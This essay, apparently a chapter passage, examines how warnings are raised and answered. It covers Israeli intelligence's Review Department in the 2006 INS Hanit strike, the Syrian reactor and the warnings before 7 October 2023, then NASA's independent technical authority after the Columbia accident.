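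Kashi asked the officers whether Iran had anything suitable to give Hezbollah. It did, since it made missiles that could hit ships from the shore. He then asked whether Iran would refuse if Hezbollah requested them, which seemed unlikely because Iran had already supplied armed drones and rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. When he asked whether Hezbollah might turn the missiles down if Iran offered them, the class laughed. Kashi concluded that either Israel had failed to collect the evidence or its analysts had not understood it. He told the officers to reread the files on the assumption that Hezbollah already had the missiles.

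Back in his office, he tried the exercise himself. He found several reports, received over a period of time, that Hezbollah had shore-to-sea missiles. Some stated or hinted that these were the long-range C-802. The next day he wrote to naval intelligence's research department, copying research offices in Aman, that analysts had apparently not absorbed the information and that it had not reached operational units.

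In a draft reply in July 2003, naval intelligence wrote that it knew of the reports, but that it made no sense for Iran to give such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist organisation that was not a state. This was a poor argument, given what Iran had already supplied, but Kashi couldn't say so because nobody sent him the draft. He didn't press naval intelligence for an answer. He put the matter in a file of unsolved questions, which he reviewed every month, and for more than three years he found nothing new.

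On the morning of 14 July 2006, two days into the war with Hezbollah, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships. Most said no. One lieutenant colonel said that it had shore-to-sea missiles, but he offered only a gut feeling. The Jerusalem Post reports that senior officers dismissed such a warning that morning as "imaginary and groundless". Around midday the lieutenant colonel put his view in a personal letter to colleagues, including the head of the Review Department, which held the evidence he lacked. A few hours remained to combine that evidence with his hunch, but the letter changed nothing.

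That evening Hezbollah launched C-802 missiles at INS Hanit, one of Israel's most advanced warships, off Beirut. According to Even and colleagues, one missile stuck on its launcher and electronic jamming diverted a second, which sank a cargo ship with an Egyptian crew. The third hit a crane at the Hanit's stern and killed four sailors, and it could easily have killed many more. An officer had switched off the ship's missile defence about an hour earlier. Greenberg writes in *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* that the army's report found the crew had not prepared for such an attack.

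### What the file preserved

Kashi's file of unsolved questions preserved the warning as a dated document. The morning after the strike, Aman's chief told Kashi that the navy's commander wanted to know why nobody had ever mentioned these missiles. Kashi mentioned his letter, and a quick search found the unsent reply.

But no inquiry called him as a witness. In October he learned by chance that the chief of staff was about to hear the navy's findings, and asked to attend. The naval team blamed the strike partly on a lack of intelligence warning. Kashi then described the letter, and the chief of staff had the intelligence part of the inquiry redone. Without the letter, the army might have concluded that Israel had not known. Some outsiders had already concluded that, including the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), which blamed Israeli intelligence for failing to detect the missiles.

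Other reports broadly support Kashi's story, though not his central role in it. DefenceTalk's *The Lessons of War, Israeli Navy was warned* (2006) carries a Haaretz report from August, weeks before Kashi spoke up, which found that Aman, the General Staff's intelligence branch, had long ago told the navy to assume that Hezbollah had such a missile. Naval officers told the inquiry that they had not known, while Aman insisted that it had passed on the information in 2003. The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* reports that the inquiry found a major intelligence failure. The chief of staff reprimanded the officers involved but let them stay in the army, as Katz reports in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*.

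The file did not change how the navy saw the threat or defended its ships. Kashi's monthly check was a good habit, and few organisations have anything like it for the sixth step of the path, reopening a warning when new evidence arrives. But he was checking for new intelligence, and the reports he already had were good enough to justify a reply from the navy. He needed to chase that reply, which is the fourth step. Even and colleagues partly accept this when they ask whether sending the assessment was enough, or whether the department should have found out what the navy had done with it.

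In 2008 Aman's chief, Amos Yadlin, made replies to ipcha papers compulsory. The Research Division had to answer each paper in writing, and Yadlin or the division's head had to chair a discussion of it. This rule would not have covered Kashi's letter, which was an ordinary review paper sent to another service. The rule was also not always followed where it applied. In August 2010, at Yadlin's request, the department wrote an ipcha paper arguing that Egypt's generals opposed President Mubarak's plans for his succession and that suppressed public anger might break out. The division never circulated a response, and nobody held the required discussion, although the department asked for it. A more junior officer, who ran the division's section for the area, thought his analysts should hear the argument and invited the reviewers to present it on 17 January 2011, eight days before the Egyptian revolution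 began.

### The reactor in Syria

The most successful challenge in the officers' chapter came from a line analyst, identified as Major Y., who headed a section in the Research Division's branch for nuclear programmes. He had good reason to be careful, because he had thought the evidence for an active Iraqi nuclear programme sufficient and the evidence for a Libyan one insufficient, and was wrong both times. After the Libyan surprise, the chairman of the Knesset's *Committee of Enquiry into the Intelligence System* (2004) had called it intolerable that Israel might be similarly blind elsewhere. But analysts had learned from the failure to find the expected weapons in Iraq that they should not infer a threat from circumstantial evidence.

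In January 2006 Major Y. circulated a paper suggesting that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, on the Euphrates. He had the idea while on a course, away from the daily flow of reports. He called the paper a basis for brainstorming, labelled his theory "outside the box", and included the rival view that Syria had no military nuclear programme. He later explained that he had presented the theory from the start as a kind of ipcha mistabra to reduce the risk of seeming foolish and irresponsible.

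The paper also recommended searching aerial and satellite imagery for suspicious buildings near the river. Because imagery could test the theory, it was easier to pursue than Even's, which only a withdrawal could test. Aman's imagery analysts picked out the right building that July. Major Y.'s direct superior backed him, but colleagues in the division's northern section mocked the idea. Only weeks before conclusive proof arrived, an outside expert told him in front of his officers that he was delusional. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

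The Review Department was no help on the main point. In November 2006 it wrote that Syria was secretly doing early-stage research that might have nuclear uses. The department's imagination failed too, as Even and colleagues admit. But Major Y. used its best-known form of argument as protection, which is the clearest evidence in these cases that the department had affected how analysts behaved.

### How to score a reviewer

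Even and colleagues would judge the department by its effect on people's thinking rather than by how often it is right. The wider book takes the same view. In a passage that INSS quotes, it says the department succeeds in that it "encourages competition over the interpretation".

In the officers' own cases, the department did better on accuracy, the test they reject, than on influence. It was largely right about the first years after the withdrawal and right about the missile, but the officers conclude that it had little ability to change intelligence assessments or army policy.

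Influence is also a poor measure on its own, because a reviewer can influence people in the wrong direction. If Aman had trusted the department more in November 2006, it might have taken longer to find the reactor. In 2011 the Research Division thought Syria's President Assad would probably fall, while the department argued consistently that he would survive. A year later the division stopped giving probabilities and listed five possible outcomes. Even and colleagues are pleased that the department created tension around the right question. But five scenarios without probabilities are harder to check than a wrong forecast, so it's not obvious that the analysts' thinking had improved.

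Accuracy must therefore count for something, but a simple tally would mislead. When the analysts asked the reviewers in January 2011 what they personally expected in Egypt, the reviewers said an orderly succession was highly likely, as the division believed, but the risk of mass protest was greater than the division thought. A tally might count their ipcha paper as a success and their own main forecast as a failure. As Even and colleagues also concede, Assad survived partly because Russia and Iran intervened, and the department had not necessarily been right for the right reasons.

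The chapter's examples also pose a selection problem. Around 2008 the department produced several dozen papers a year, only a handful of them ipcha papers. The chapter includes four stories, one mainly about other people's work. Nobody outside Aman can say how many of the remaining papers warned of things that never happened.

The department's reviewers choose where to object, so they could be right in most of their disputes with the Research Division and still be unable to do its daily work. The officers' conclusion that a regularly more accurate department should replace the division therefore doesn't follow.

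A fairer test would compare how often the dissents proved right with the chance Aman gave them. Suppose the department argues against Aman's assessment in a hundred cases, Aman gives the opposite view a one-in-ten chance each time, and that view proves right in thirty. The department would have been wrong seventy times, but its record would show that Aman was far too confident. If the opposite view proved right only ten times, Aman's confidence would have been about right. This comparison would require numerical probabilities from Aman and many more cases than the chapter describes.

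The score should also depend on the drawbacks of acting on each warning. Acting on Even's papers meant giving up territory that Israel had held for years, so a prime minister could reasonably demand a strong case. Acting on Kashi's letter meant telling ships' captains about the C-802 and keeping their missile defences on near Lebanon. This had a drawback too, since the Hanit's captain had apparently switched off some systems because Israeli aircraft were so active nearby. But the drawback was small enough that the navy should have taken precautions even if it thought Kashi was probably wrong.

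## The department's warnings in September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza, killed more than 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Until that morning, Aman's official view was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet so that it could govern Gaza and improve the economy there. Most officers also thought Hamas was too weak for a large attack. The head of the Review Department says he disputed the official view four times in late September.

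### Four warnings in a week

The officer, whom the press has not named, gave his account in a letter of 3 December 2023. Israel's Channel 12 reported on the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes it. He wrote that he had sent two papers setting out his thesis, dated 21 and 26 September, to all decision-makers in the army and the government. On 26 September he also gave a speech on it at Aman's annual strategic assessment session. The next day he repeated the argument at a weekly debate in front of Aman's chief, Aharon Haliva. A year earlier, Haliva had publicly predicted at least five more years of quiet in Gaza, as the intelligence historian Uri Bar-Yosef recalls in a chapter for Maarachot.

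The officer claimed that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel". He thought Hamas had noticed that its strategic situation was changing. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Presumably Hamas would be worse off if it waited. His argument, like Shmuel Even's papers on Lebanon, was based on the other side's interests and did not depend on any sign that Hamas was getting ready.

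In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he did not specify the date, form or scale of the confrontation. Earlier confrontations with Hamas had mostly involved rockets and air strikes, so a minister who fully believed him could have sent more air-defence batteries south and left the border as it was. The department challenged the half of the conception that concerned what Hamas wanted, but it would be too generous to say that it predicted 7 October.

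His reasons may also have been incomplete. Kuperwasser writes in *The "Perfect Storm" that Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October* that Iran and Hezbollah already knew the outline of Hamas's plan in 2022. The Saudi talks might explain the timing of the attack, but not why Hamas had spent years preparing for it.

There are reasons to doubt the letter. The officer wrote it eight weeks after the attack, when everyone in Aman had a reason to show that they had seen it coming, and Channel 12 quoted the letter rather than the papers. Two well-informed writers also do not support his account. Kuperwasser writes that it is not known whether the department dissented about Hamas's intentions. Bar-Yosef writes that, as far as is known, nobody of middle or senior rank in Israeli intelligence challenged the idea that Hamas was deterred.

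Still, the officer's account is probably true in outline. He named dates, a wide circulation list and two meetings with many witnesses, so his colleagues could easily have exposed a false claim. If the account is true, the papers seem to have made little impression, since Kuperwasser and Bar-Yosef either had not heard of them or did not think them worth mentioning.

### What happened after delivery

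On this account, the officer took the warning through the first three steps of the path within days, raising it, writing it down and getting it to the people who could decide. This was progress from 1973, when Siman-Tov's papers never left his own headquarters.

The trouble began at the fourth step, the Research Division's reply. Yadlin's 2008 rule required the division to respond in writing to any ipcha paper. The Times of Israel does not say whether the September papers counted as ipcha papers, and it mentions no reply.

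About two weeks before the attack, Kuperwasser writes, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. The Review Department's first paper, which presented a contrary thesis, appeared at about the same time and may have prompted the request. Aman had the Review Department for this kind of job, but it had the assessment checked by the people who had written it. It gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in the Research Division, who found no reason to change the view that Hamas did not want an escalation.

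The army did not act either, although even a warning without a date or scale justified inexpensive precautions such as repairing the observation balloons around Gaza. According to a civilian inquiry that Bar-Yosef cites, only three of the six balloons were working at dawn on 7 October. The army had also moved some of its troops from the Gaza border to the West Bank. Bar-Yosef rejects the excuse that officers expected Hamas to raid one or two villages at most. He points out that in 1973 Moshe Dayan called the possible loss of two or three villages on the Golan an unprecedented catastrophe, and the army began to reinforce the area at once.

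The last chance to reopen the question came on the night before the attack, when Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Shin Bet had planted the cards to give warning of an attack. Tamir Hayman, Aman's chief until 2021, described them as a red button that "screams war" when it flashes. But as *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) notes, Hamas had switched on such cards during earlier exercises, and officials decided that this was another one. Zeira had reasoned similarly about Egypt's fourth build-up.

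Kuperwasser describes a calculation that nobody made that night. If, judging by the signs, there was a 30 per cent chance that Hamas was planning a limited ground raid, and a 30 per cent chance that any such raid would come at once, then the chance of an immediate raid was 9 per cent. That is low, but more than enough to justify waking the troops on the border. Anyone who had taken the department's papers seriously would have put the chance that Hamas was planning a raid higher than 30 per cent.

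Amit Saar, who ran the Research Division, later said that he could not have changed the conception about Hamas in a single night. Anyone starting from nothing probably couldn't have, but the contrary thesis had been circulating for sixteen days. The chief of staff, who learned of the signs at 3.20 a.m., then held consultations without any intelligence officers, so nobody was there to remind him of the thesis. Shapira argues in *Early Warning Revisited* that intelligence officers and commanders have to create a warning in partnership, but there was little partnership that night.

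### The sergeant who knew the plan

V., a sergeant in Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, had the details that the department lacked. In 2018 and 2022, Israeli intelligence had obtained versions of a Hamas plan, which Israelis called Jericho Wall, to defeat the army's Gaza Division and seize towns in the south. In 2023 V. was following the exercises in which Hamas practised the plan.

The Jerusalem Post describes an e-mail she sent on 6 July, headed "Death in the Kibbutz at all Costs". It was about a late-May exercise by two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's assault force, watched by senior Hamas figures. The men had trained with jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft. Hanauer and Connell quote her conclusion that this was "a plan designed to start a war". Several colleagues agreed with her, but a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me."

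Shortly before the attack, she warned several officers again by e-mail, including the Gaza Division's intelligence officer. She borrowed Ezekiel's image of a coming sword and urged them to warn the people. According to The Jerusalem Post, she argued that Hamas had rehearsed the plan heavily and already had forces able to carry it out.

About two months before the attack, Bar-Yosef writes, the officer who tracked raids for the Gaza Division also noticed that Hamas's training matched Jericho Wall. The division's intelligence officer called the idea of a broad attack "pompous" and did not mention it when the chief of staff visited. On 19 September, two days before the department's first paper, a Unit 8200 document circulated within the division. According to the broadcaster Kan, in a report carried by Nordot (2024), it described plans to attack bases and villages and take up to 250 hostages.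 The army's worst-case scenario at the time was a few dozen attackers crossing at three points.

Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the division's intelligence officer on 7 October, disputes the blame. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) describes his petition against dismissal, which a court rejected. Amidror says V. found the exercise because he had ordered a search for such exercises. He also quotes a message telling her he wanted to raise her assessment, "not to bring the assessment down". He called a discussion to test the division's assumptions and says a summary reached the chief of staff's level.

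He may have sincerely wanted to test the assumptions, but he did not invite V., who knew the most about the evidence against them. He also concedes that he scheduled the discussion for after the autumn holidays, and Hamas attacked on the last of them. It is hard to see how he could have circulated a summary before the attack unless there was more than one meeting.

V. could have filed a formal "different opinion" paper, which Unit 8200 called the personal duty to warn, but e-mailed a short list of officers instead. Kuperwasser writes that nobody filed such a paper before 7 October, and he believes one from V. would have reached senior levels and compelled a response. He seems right that it would have reached senior levels, but it is doubtful that it would have forced an answer, since the Research Division had ignored its duty to answer the department's paper on Egypt in 2010.

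### Two halves of an argument

Aman's conception was that Hamas did not want a large war and could not fight one. The department argued against the first belief and V. against the second. Each argument was easier to dismiss without the other. An officer who thought Hamas was deterred could read V.'s evidence as a report on ambitious training, and one who thought Hamas was weak could read the department's papers as a forecast of rocket fire.

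No published account shows that anyone connected the two, or that the department's head had seen V.'s e-mails. The timing of Hamas's large annual exercise would have especially helped him. For three years Hamas had held it in December, near the anniversary of its founding, but in 2023 it did so on 12 September. Kuperwasser counts this among the signs that Aman should have heeded. It was also the kind of change in routine that Siman-Tov had looked for in 1973, and it fitted the department's claim that Hamas would act soon.

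In 2023 the department had only a hunch, as a naval officer had in the Hanit case, when the department itself held the evidence. This time the evidence was in the Gaza Division's inboxes. An article in The Jerusalem Post by a former deputy foreign minister helps explain why the department didn't have it. The department was too small for the volume of material, so its staff worked mainly from finished reports and research summaries. V.'s warnings were not in the reports that senior officers read, so a reviewer who depended on those reports would have missed them too.

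Even the head of the Research Division did not know about Jericho Wall, according to Kuperwasser. The intelligence officers of Southern Command and the Gaza Division had known about it but either disregarded or forgot it.

### Why the papers changed nothing

The department's size and its reliance on summaries explain why its thesis was thin, but not why the people who received it did so little with it. The former deputy minister also blames the department's subordination to Aman's chief, which makes it hard for a critic to win promotion. That is a fair objection to the design, but there is no sign that Haliva stopped these papers or limited their circulation.

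Kuperwasser's main explanation is that people discounted the department because they knew it did not necessarily hold the views it put forward. In his letter the officer called the thesis "my central claim", which suggests that he believed it, but his readers in September may not have been able to tell.

Aman had also lost much of its interest in warning of war. In another chapter for Maarachot, Ofer Guterman, David Siman-Tov and Ehud Eiran argue that such warning had been Aman's organising idea for decades but no longer was by 2023. Kuperwasser gives two examples. After 1973, Aman listed enemy actions that would oblige it to issue a warning even if they had an innocent explanation, and the Research Division discussed them daily. To his knowledge, both practices had lapsed long before the attack. If such a list had still been in use, the early exercise might have triggered a warning without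 anyone having to persuade colleagues about Hamas's intentions.

Political leaders shared the conception and had built a policy on it. Bar-Yosef argues that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to keep Hamas in power in Gaza as a counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, so that he could avoid negotiating over the West Bank. Stein (2024) also attributes the failure partly to leaders' worldviews and priorities, alongside psychology and organisational faults. If they are right, accepting the department's thesis meant giving up a policy as well as an estimate, and it would have been hard to persuade readers to do that with two short-notice papers.

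Kuperwasser does not think that analysts shaped their view of Hamas to please the government, and he has good evidence, since they sent it many unwelcome messages in 2023. Aman wrote four letters between March and July warning that Israel's internal conflict over judicial reform was weakening its deterrence. The Times of Israel's *Weeks before Oct. 7, IDF chief warned Netanyahu* reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, wrote to Netanyahu with a similar warning. Netanyahu thought such warnings were exaggerated. Aman's letters covered Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank, but not Gaza. By late September, ministers had therefore heard several times, from more senior people, that war was becoming more likely on other fronts. They may have seen the department's papers as one more general alarm, or as contradicting the more authoritative warnings.

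Ofer Shelah, a former member of the Knesset's defence committee, thinks the fault lies deeper than any of this. In his chapter for Maarachot, he describes intelligence briefings to politicians as largely a ritual, from which leaders take whatever supports what they have already decided. He also quotes a 2010 article by Colonel Amir Abulafia, who interviewed former senior officers. Half of them said that officers often voice dissent without hoping to persuade anyone, so that they can later show they had reservations. The letter of December 2023 would serve that purpose well, but two papers and two speeches in a week look like an attempt to persuade.

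Shelah's most troubling claim is that appointing someone to prevent an error can make things worse, because everyone else then assumes that the error is being handled, or at least that there will be somebody to blame next time. A comparison with 1973 gives this some support. Aman had no Review Department then, but its analysts were split, and several branch heads argued that the signs pointed to war. In 2023 it had the department and the "different opinion" paper, yet Bar-Yosef concludes that no analyst in the Research Division spoke up against the prevailing view of Hamas.

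The comparison is imperfect because Aman's analysts had less evidence to argue with in 2023. In 1973, Israel's sources in Egypt had reported Sadat's decision to go to war, whereas in 2023 Aman had the plan but no concrete information that Hamas intended to carry it out. It had few human sources in Gaza and had disbanded its open-source unit in 2021. Bar-Yosef also suspects that the analysts were too much alike, and Kuperwasser says that the system firmly silenced those who did speak. The silence had several possible causes, and nobody has shown that relying on the department was one of them.

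### What the inquiries found

The army published a summary of its own investigations in February 2025. In the passages Bar-Yosef quotes, the investigators say that both collection and research failed, at many levels and over many years, to understand what Hamas wanted and could do. They found that Aman's research culture lacked "criticism, doubt and argument". They also identified several moments when new information could have undermined the conception. Reliance on one secret collection tool, they found, had for years displaced other kinds of intelligence.

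Later reviewers have mostly agreed. Roni Numa, a reserve general who investigated the failures, also blames dependence on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026), who used to head Aman's department for Palestinian affairs, sees a repeat of the patterns of 1973, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy.

A state commission of inquiry could summon the department's head and read his papers, which would settle whether ministers received them and whether anyone replied. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no such commission because politicians could not agree on who should appoint its members (Yonatan, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*, 2026). On 25 November 2026, the newly elected Knesset voted 65 to 50 to give initial approval to a bill that would create one. Netanyahu, by then a caretaker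 prime minister, had long opposed a commission, while Gadi Eisenkot, whose task is to form the next government, had campaigned for one (Al-Monitor, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*, 2026). The commission would have five members and a year to produce an interim report. The bill needs three more readings (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026).

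### A stronger department or a separate body

Aman has not waited for a commission to begin making changes. Its chief decided after the attack to strengthen the Review Department, according to the former deputy minister, who gives no figures for staff or budget. Kuperwasser says that Aman and Shin Bet have both begun to improve their internal review. Much of the wider reform has focused instead on the front line. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the army has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and given combat brigades their own collection experts. These changes should help commanders during a war, but they do little to make anyone question beforehand whether a war is coming.

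The former deputy minister wants an independent national oversight body, set up by law outside the defence establishment. It would report regularly to the prime minister, the defence minister, the security cabinet and the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. It would have unrestricted access to every intelligence agency's raw data and the computing power, including AI, to search it. Its staff would include psychologists, academics and technologists who had not made their careers in the army. Kuperwasser would go less far, suggesting that Israel consider giving a national body a share in strategic assessment. He puts self-criticism by analysts first, and wants every assessment to state its probability, the alternatives and its writers' doubts.

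Shelah objects that Israel has tried such plans before. Committees have proposed new advisers and review bodies since the 1960s, but most of the proposals came to nothing or did not last, often because, as with the intelligence adviser, neither agency heads nor prime ministers wanted a go-between. Shelah would start with how people talk in meetings. His diagnosis is probably right, but it is hard to act on because he offers few ways to change a culture and no way to tell whether it has changed.

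Independence might not have helped in September 2023, since the department's papers apparently reached the government without it. Access to raw material might have helped, because a reviewer who could search Unit 8200's traffic for Hamas exercises could have found V.'s e-mails and added her evidence to his second paper. The proposal is weaker on follow-up, because it requires the new body to report but doesn't require anyone to reply. Kuperwasser met this problem in October 2022, when he asked at an open meeting of the Knesset committee whether nobody in the system was worried about the effects of a gas agreement with Lebanon, and the army's representatives refused to answer.

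## How NASA took technical decisions away from programme managers

Aman's Review Department can write to decision-makers but cannot make decisions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to go further and let independent engineers make some of the decisions. In its August 2003 report, the board considered improving procedures or grounding the shuttle, but concluded that changing who controlled the shuttle's technology had the best chance of working.

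Recommendation 7.5-1 asked NASA to set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would at a minimum:

- develop and maintain the technical standards for every shuttle project
- grant all waivers, which are written permissions to proceed although something does not meet a technical requirement
- analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for analysing how parts fail and for reporting hazards
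- analyse hazards that arise when the shuttle's parts work together
- decide what is and is not an anomalous event
- verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch
- approve the terms for recertifying the ageing shuttles.

Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

NASA had received much of this advice before. In 1986 the commission on the Challenger accident asked for a safety office independent of the programmes. NASA created one at headquarters, but gave its head no direct authority over safety work, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt it. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The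 board thought this imperfect because it wanted independent engineers involved throughout the shuttle's life, and a key would apply only at launch.

### The faults behind three of the powers

Before the accident, the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The people who wanted to launch could therefore exempt a launch from the rules. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," as Warwick reported for Flightglobal.

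The shuttle programme's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It did so whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, so the total partly reflects how hard the shuttle was to build. A more damning fact is that more than 36 per cent of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A waiver depends on what engineers know when they sign it. Going back to check is the sixth step of a warning's path, and the programme had no reliable habit of doing it.

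Taking the power to define an anomaly away from programme managers addressed a less obvious fault. Managers had declined to call the foam loss of October 2002 an in-flight anomaly, so they did not have to resolve it before the next launch. NASA's problem database also included foam strikes only if managers had declared them anomalies, so an engineer who searched it would have underestimated how often foam hit the orbiter. The programme could also approve treating an out-of-limits result as "in family", meaning within known experience.

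But labelling foam loss an anomaly had not been enough in the past. After a piece of foam about 26 inches long came off in 1992, two offices opened separate anomalies. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, one office closed its anomaly two days before the next flight by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the other decided that foam loss was not a safety issue. An independent authority would have needed to judge the reasons for closing anomalies as well as decide when to open them. The board's list partly met this need by also giving the authority the hazard reports that managers used to justify flying.

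Separate funding was meant to stop programmes from paying the people who checked their work. Shuttle managers had "bought" safety work from NASA's space centres, so a programme's budget determined how much scrutiny it received. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff belonged to the main groups that discussed the foam strike during Columbia's last flight, but were largely silent. Money was probably only part of the reason, since they also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses and would have been arguing with people who knew more.

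The board took its design from organisations that seemed to manage danger well. In SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme the US Navy created after losing the Thresher in 1963, managers could not adjust a safety requirement unless both the body responsible for it and the body that checked compliance approved. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checked Air Force launches, reported that 2.9 per cent of those launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches.

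These impressive records are weak evidence for any one feature of the design. Air Force and commercial launches surely differed in more than who checked them. The board also chose organisations because they had succeeded, so its comparison could not show how often independent authorities fail. The Navy's reactor programme had other practices that may have mattered as much, such as telling managers they had to do the critical examination themselves if nobody offered a minority opinion.

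### Engineers who test and engineers who decide

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* required NASA to prepare only a detailed plan for the new authority before the next launch, not to establish it, and then to report annually to Congress. This was realistic, since an agency can't build such a body in a few months, but it also left NASA free to redesign the authority once the shuttle was flying.

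One of NASA's first steps was to create the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which the board had not listed. In a 2004 plan, NASA described the center as drawing on technical experts from across the country to provide independent testing, analysis and review. That June, for instance, the center published a paper on how long the Hubble Space Telescope's batteries would hold enough charge to keep the telescope working.

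The centre can give worried engineers the kind of evidence Columbia's engineers badly needed, but it does not own requirements or grant waivers. The board argued that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test how well the wing's leading edge resisted impacts, as the board did after the accident. Testing helps with the fifth step of the path because ordering a check is often the smallest action a manager can take in response to a warning.

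NASA turned the board's proposal into the Independent Technical Authority, which it set out in a July 2005 policy. It was a network of people rather than a department. The administrator delegated technical authority to NASA's chief engineer, who passed parts of it to individual experts through written warrants. Some warrants covered systems such as the orbiter, the shuttle's propulsion or the International Space Station, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency.

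A warrant holder set technical requirements in that area and approved or refused departures from them. Warrant holders did not report to programme managers, and headquarters paid for their work from a common pool. Their authority equalled a programme manager's only on questions of human safety, and disputes they could not settle went to headquarters. They collected information through "trusted agents", engineers across NASA who did warrant work alongside their ordinary jobs.

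In Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005), NASA officials said the authority would instil an engineering "conscience", enforce technical requirements and verify launch readiness. The Return to Flight Task Group assessed whether NASA had carried out the board's recommendations. In a summary carried by SpaceRef, it judged that NASA had met the intent of those on management because the programme no longer directly controlled requirements.

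Seven of the group's members added a more critical statement in August 2005. In a passage also published by SpaceRef, they wrote that much of the workforce understood what had gone wrong, but that leadership failings had made the return to flight take longer and cost more than necessary. They mostly criticised managers, whom the new authority did not replace.

### How the authority could fail

NASA also asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology how it could tell whether the authority was working. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, treated the authority as a safety device that might fail. They first defined the hazard it was supposed to control as poor decisions by engineers and managers leading to an accident. They then listed what would prevent this, such as having qualified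 experts make safety decisions, and traced each requirement to the people at NASA responsible for it. This exposed some gaps, and some overlaps that could lead to conflict.

The researchers considered four ways the authority might fail. It could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that had too little effect. They applied these to each part of NASA's structure and listed about 250 risks. Forbidding something safe is a risk because an authority that keeps doing so loses support, and people may then ignore it when it is right.

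To find out which risks to watch, the team built a computer simulation from nine models, including models of the shuttle's age, the launch rate, the skills of the safety staff, how NASA learned from incidents, and the authority itself. Each model's results fed into others. For example, a higher launch rate could raise managers' expectations and so increase schedule pressure. The team ran the simulation 200 times, each time randomly changing the settings that described the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction.

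In more than 75 per cent of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and credible, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the others, where it had too few staff, too little money or too little support, its influence rose and then collapsed. As its credibility fell, it could do less about risk, and accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use them. They were overwhelmed with problems and issued many waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

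The authority's influence also declined in the successful runs, though slowly. With few accidents, people began to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. The safety analyses got worse, and so did the authority's decisions, which relied on them. By preventing accidents, a good safety body removes the most persuasive evidence that it is needed. Safe landings had similarly made foam loss look harmless, although those landings were safe only by luck.

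The 75 per cent figure is the share of runs that went well within a range of settings the researchers had chosen, not the probability that NASA's reform would succeed. The simulated timescale is also odd. In one successful run, a serious incident comes at about month 850, roughly 70 years in, but NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 30 years of flights. The authority's own programme in the chief engineer's office helped to pay for the research, though the findings were unflattering. The simulation is best read as a careful argument about how such a body weakens over time.

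The simulation's most practical results concern what to monitor. Waivers were a late warning sign, rising sharply only once risk was already climbing fast. The number of incidents awaiting investigation gave an earlier warning. The authority's staff at first worked faster to keep up, but then they cut corners, so their fixes were less effective and more incidents followed. The researchers also suggested watching whether the best engineers still wanted warrants, because staff usually know which jobs carry prestige.

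### Keeping engineers close to the hardware

Dulac and colleagues also found a weakness in how the authority got its information. Unlike the warrant holders, the trusted agents were not protected from programme budgets and schedules. They still worked on the projects they were helping to judge, and they might become less alert to safety problems when they were busy.

If the agents were also separated from the projects, they could lose touch with the hardware and then have to rely on the projects' own accounts of it. The old safety offices had this problem to some extent, since the other side in a meeting almost always had more information than they did. The Navy's reactor programme dealt with it by regularly moving key headquarters staff into field jobs.

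Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, redesigned technical authority in 2006, after the first of two planned test flights, to bring it closer to the work. NASA abolished the warrants and gave the authority to the engineering departments at its centres, whose staff already did technical work for the projects. Each project's chief engineer was part of a chain of authority that ran through the centre's director to the administrator and bypassed the programme manager. Outstanding specialists could become technical fellows, who advised the whole agency on their discipline but had no authority over programmes.

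In e-mails to staff in April and May 2006, Griffin explained who would certify what before a flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager that the programme had met them, and the safety organisation that the manager had complied. Griffin also rejected the idea that engineers at the centres owned every requirement. They could argue their case about what a mission should achieve, but the programme's managers would make the final decision unless the administrator's office overruled them.

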